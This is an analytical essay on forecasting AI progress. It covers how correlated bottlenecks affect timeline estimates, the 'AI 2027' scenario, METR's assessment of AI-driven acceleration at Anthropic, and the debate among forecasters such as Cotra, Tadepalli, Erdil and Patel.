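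Several things besides judgment contribute to that gap. Naam's METR figures are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Employees who know a project well finish the same work faster than METR's newcomers would, so it counts as a shorter task. METR also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people grade the whole result than when a program runs tests on it. The gap also seems smaller at a 50% success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a horizon of a little under three hours, or about a fourteenth of a work week.

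The earlier calculation about GPT-4 shows why even a small share of such work matters. Any weakness that caused more than about 1% of GPT-4's failures on METR's suite must have improved since. But if poor judgment causes a tenth of an agent's failures on a research project and that judgment does not improve, the agent's horizon on the project can grow at most tenfold, which is one year of progress at the current rate on the software trend.

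## What forecasts assume about the remaining bottlenecks

Anyone who forecasts when agents will take over whole jobs must make an assumption about how weaknesses such as poor judgment will disappear. The weaknesses could disappear one after another, in parallel, or all together from a common cause such as more computing power. This assumption can affect the forecast more than the estimate for any single weakness.

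### Four advances and one date

Suppose a job needs four abilities that agents still lack, and each is 70% likely to arrive by a given date. If the four advances are independent, the chance of having them all by then is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that either all four arrive in time or none does, the chance is 70%.

Both figures assume that researchers can work on all four at once. To include the case where each advance has to wait for the one before it, suppose an advance takes a year on average once work on it begins, with the same chance of success each month. A single advance then has a 70% chance of arriving within a little over 14 months.

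| How the advances arrive | Chance of all four in that time | Average wait for all four |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 3% | 4 years |
| Side by side, independently | 24% | 2.1 years |
| Together, from a common cause | 70% | 1 year |

A common cause rarely makes all the advances succeed or fail together. Suppose computing power is equally likely to grow quickly or slowly, and each advance is 95% likely if it grows quickly and 45% likely if it grows slowly. Each advance is still 70% likely overall, but the chance of all four is 43% if they are otherwise independent. If the advances compete for the same researchers, the chance could also fall below the 24% expected for fully independent advances.

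The list of necessary advances can be wrong too. A forecaster who leaves one out will expect success too early. The opposite error is to treat an advance as necessary when something else could replace it. If each of the four advances has an independent substitute that is also 70% likely, the chance of meeting each need rises to 91%, and the chance of meeting all four rises from 24% to 69%. Such substitution has happened on EdgeBench, where a more capable model made up for about ten hours of experience.

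Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasters could underestimate progress by treating obstacles as independent and multiplying the odds of overcoming each one, when the obstacles are in fact overcome together. They could also do so by expecting each advance to take too long.

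Todd's March 2025 forecast relied on four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation at the time of use, and better harnesses. These are at least partly substitutes, so if one had stalled, the others could have kept improving the models. All four have kept working so far, and progress has been even faster than he forecast.

### The gaps in "AI 2027"

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI automates coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027.

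One of the forecasts behind the scenario started from the date when AI would match strong human experts on RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of research engineering tasks. The forecasters then listed the gaps between such a system and one that could replace a laboratory's best programmers. The system would still have to handle longer tasks and larger codebases, work without ready-made feedback, manage several projects at once, learn the specialised skills of a frontier laboratory, and become cheap and fast enough. They estimated how long each gap would take to close and added up the times, allowing for AI to speed up some of the work.

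Adding up the time estimates for each gap is right if each estimate covers only the time that remains after the earlier gaps have closed. If each estimate is for closing one gap on its own, the total is too long, because laboratories work on several gaps at once and a better model may narrow them all.

Correlation also affects a sum of waits, though it doesn't change the average. Four waits that average a year each will average four years in total. But if all four tend to be short or long together, the chance of finishing all of them in a little over 14 months rises from 3% to as much as 26%. The chance of a very long total wait rises as well.

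The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its authors' central forecasts. In *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten), one of them says that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028, that others on the team had later medians, and that readers might treat the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast outcome. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July. At 65%, the advance from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

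The group's later AI Futures Model instead describes milestones by the "effective compute" they require, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. This ties progress in many abilities to one quantity, so the model treats bottlenecks more like effects of a common cause than like separate gaps.

The model first used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute would produce an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any would, and because forecasters disagree about how the horizon trend will bend. They extrapolate the growth of the speedup minus one. For example, if programmers work 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra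 0.5 doubles every six months, the speedup reaches 2 after six months, 3 after 12 months and 5 after 18 months.

This method doesn't require a list of gaps, because anything that slows programmers down today already lowers the measured speedup. However, it can miss a bottleneck that will matter only once the other work is much faster.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is now the main evidence for faster forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens.

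The public case for a doubled rate of progress rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests this estimate may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

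METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors contributed more in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR is confident that training compute has not grown fast enough to explain the change. Lorica also notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

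METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR examined or how closely. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

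A bottleneck can also be hard to see before it becomes important. Work that takes 5% of researchers' time hardly slows a laboratory now, but if AI could not help with it, Amdahl's law would limit the total speedup to a factor of 20. METR's finding is therefore better evidence about the next year than about the whole period before superintelligence.

### How much faster the researchers would have to work

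Doubling the rate of progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed, and Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, better algorithms have to supply all of the acceleration. Algorithms would have to improve three times as fast as before if they had supplied half of the earlier growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they had supplied two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

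Finding better algorithms takes experiments as well as researchers. Cotra assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If compute stays fixed, a two- to threefold speedup therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

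In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about 12 times as fast. If that were true of all their work, the part that AI does not speed up could have taken at most a twelfth of the time they spent working before AI. So either very few bottlenecks remain in their jobs, or they were thinking mainly of the tasks that AI does well.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks the reported speedups are far too high. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should be willing to lose 91% of its experiment compute rather than give up frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts these answers into a speedup of about 1.3 times.

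That figure probably understates the effect of AI, because OpenAI's question compared current models with an older model rather than with no AI. Even so, it is far below seven or twelve. Both sets of answers could be accurate only if the two companies differed enormously.

Tadepalli's other explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic runs more experiments. METR dismissed faster growth in training compute as a cause, but not faster growth in the compute used to test ideas. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, and if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than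 half of the acceleration to AI after accounting for experiment compute.

The extra compute is inferred from what would be sensible for Anthropic to do, so it does not refute METR's estimate. Credit is also hard to divide when two inputs are complements. If AI gives researchers more ideas and Anthropic therefore buys more compute to test them, either input could reasonably get the credit for the result. For forecasting, though, it matters which input can keep growing. An AI model can speed up more researchers as soon as it is ready, while extra experiments need chips, money and electricity.

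Greenblatt's formula also assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute, which would not be true under a stricter bottleneck. Kwa discusses the equivalent question for programming, and a commenter points out that if coding and other work each took half of researchers' time and neither could replace the other, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. A much larger increase in code would be evidence against a strict bottleneck, if the extra code was useful.

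### From Anthropic's pace to a date

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimates to mean that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This roughly matches the published figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

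Their main milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They estimated its date in several ways:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speedups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
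| Extend the growth in speedup per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The five dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods behind them depend on recent data from Anthropic. If those data overstate the acceleration, the dates that rely on them will all be too early. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the five estimates were independent. Correlation between advances also matters, because it makes joint success more likely than multiplying their separate probabilities suggests.

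The February date is also the least secure. A speedup of 1.7 was very unlikely under the model, so filtering for it keeps only unusual runs, and the date depends on whatever those runs have in common. The date becomes later if the runs must also match an estimated speedup of 1.2 in May. Lifland and colleagues call their analysis of why the model was wrong highly preliminary.

Research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running, is the ability that matters most in this forecast. The first method assumes that taste will keep improving at its recent pace as models become more capable. The forecast therefore includes taste among the abilities AI must acquire, but treats it as improving along with the others, not as a separate problem that might take years. The weak research judgment in Epoch AI's November tests shows why extending this trend in a straight line is a strong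 assumption, though it doesn't show that taste has stopped improving.

All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. This requires AI to surpass the experts very soon after the superhuman researcher arrives. If the researcher had a 70% chance of arriving in 2027, for example, AI would have to surpass the experts by the end of that year in half of those cases for an overall chance of 35%, and in 93% of them for an overall chance of 65%.

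Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns only AI research. People who expect a longer wait often accept that AI will automate its own development, but think that progress in other fields depends on things such as collecting data there. Faster research at Anthropic is little evidence against that view. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for AI research therefore has much more support than their forecast for all other expert work.

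### Erdil, Patel and the missing abilities

Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI and a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, expects this second step to take much longer. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

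In April 2025, Erdil and a co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, gave dates of 2045 or later. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025) summarises their case as one about complementary innovations, hardware growth and the wider economy. On this view, AI needs several things besides better reasoning, and more reasoning does not make up for a lack of the others. Erdil has also treated general agency, the ability to pursue goals independently in unfamiliar situations, as a much harder problem than the specialised intelligence AI already excels at.

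If the chance of success were the same each year, a 20% chance by the start of 2029 would reach 50% in about 2033, but Erdil's 50% date is 2040. This may be because the two forecasts are about different events, and full automation is the harder one. The figures would also make sense if Erdil thinks the bottlenecks might be solved together soon, but expects a long wait if they are not.

Patel, whose 2025 essay presented continual learning as the great missing ability, has since moved to shorter timelines. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

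Patel's reasons are the speed of progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, especially mathematics, and what that speed implies for AI research. Patel also cites METR's assessment as evidence that AI is already speeding up its own development. Once AI automates AI research, Patel expects a great deal of progress to happen within a single year.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), written later in November, Patel still says that agents are less productive because they lack abilities needed to learn on the job, and that it is "totally wrong" to think GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. He seems to have changed his mind about whether continual learning has to come first. If AI can become an excellent researcher without it, automated researchers can help to invent it.

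Patel's forecast therefore assumes that one advance comes first and that faster research then produces the others. Erdil expects more of the missing abilities to remain separate problems. Patel's argument is strongest for research that ends in a measurable score, such as making a training run more efficient. It is weaker for continual learning, because testing whether an agent has become better at a job after six months may take six months, even with many more AI researchers.

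Continued growth in coding speed would not settle the disagreement, because it is consistent with both views. The strongest evidence against Patel's view would be if a laboratory automated nearly all of its AI research but, a few years later, its agents still didn't improve with experience at ordinary jobs. An earlier warning would be if researchers became much faster but models improved no faster than they do today, which would suggest that experiments had become the limit rather than ideas.

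Erdil would look wrong if agents became much better at learning on the job, judging open-ended work and acting in unfamiliar settings within a year or so of automating AI research, because the separate problems would have turned out to share a solution. His predictions for 2027 are a less useful test. He expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, and robots that do simple jobs such as folding laundry at about human speed. Success at these would also fit Kokotajlo's and Patel's forecasts, and failure would be a bigger problem for Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in the same year.
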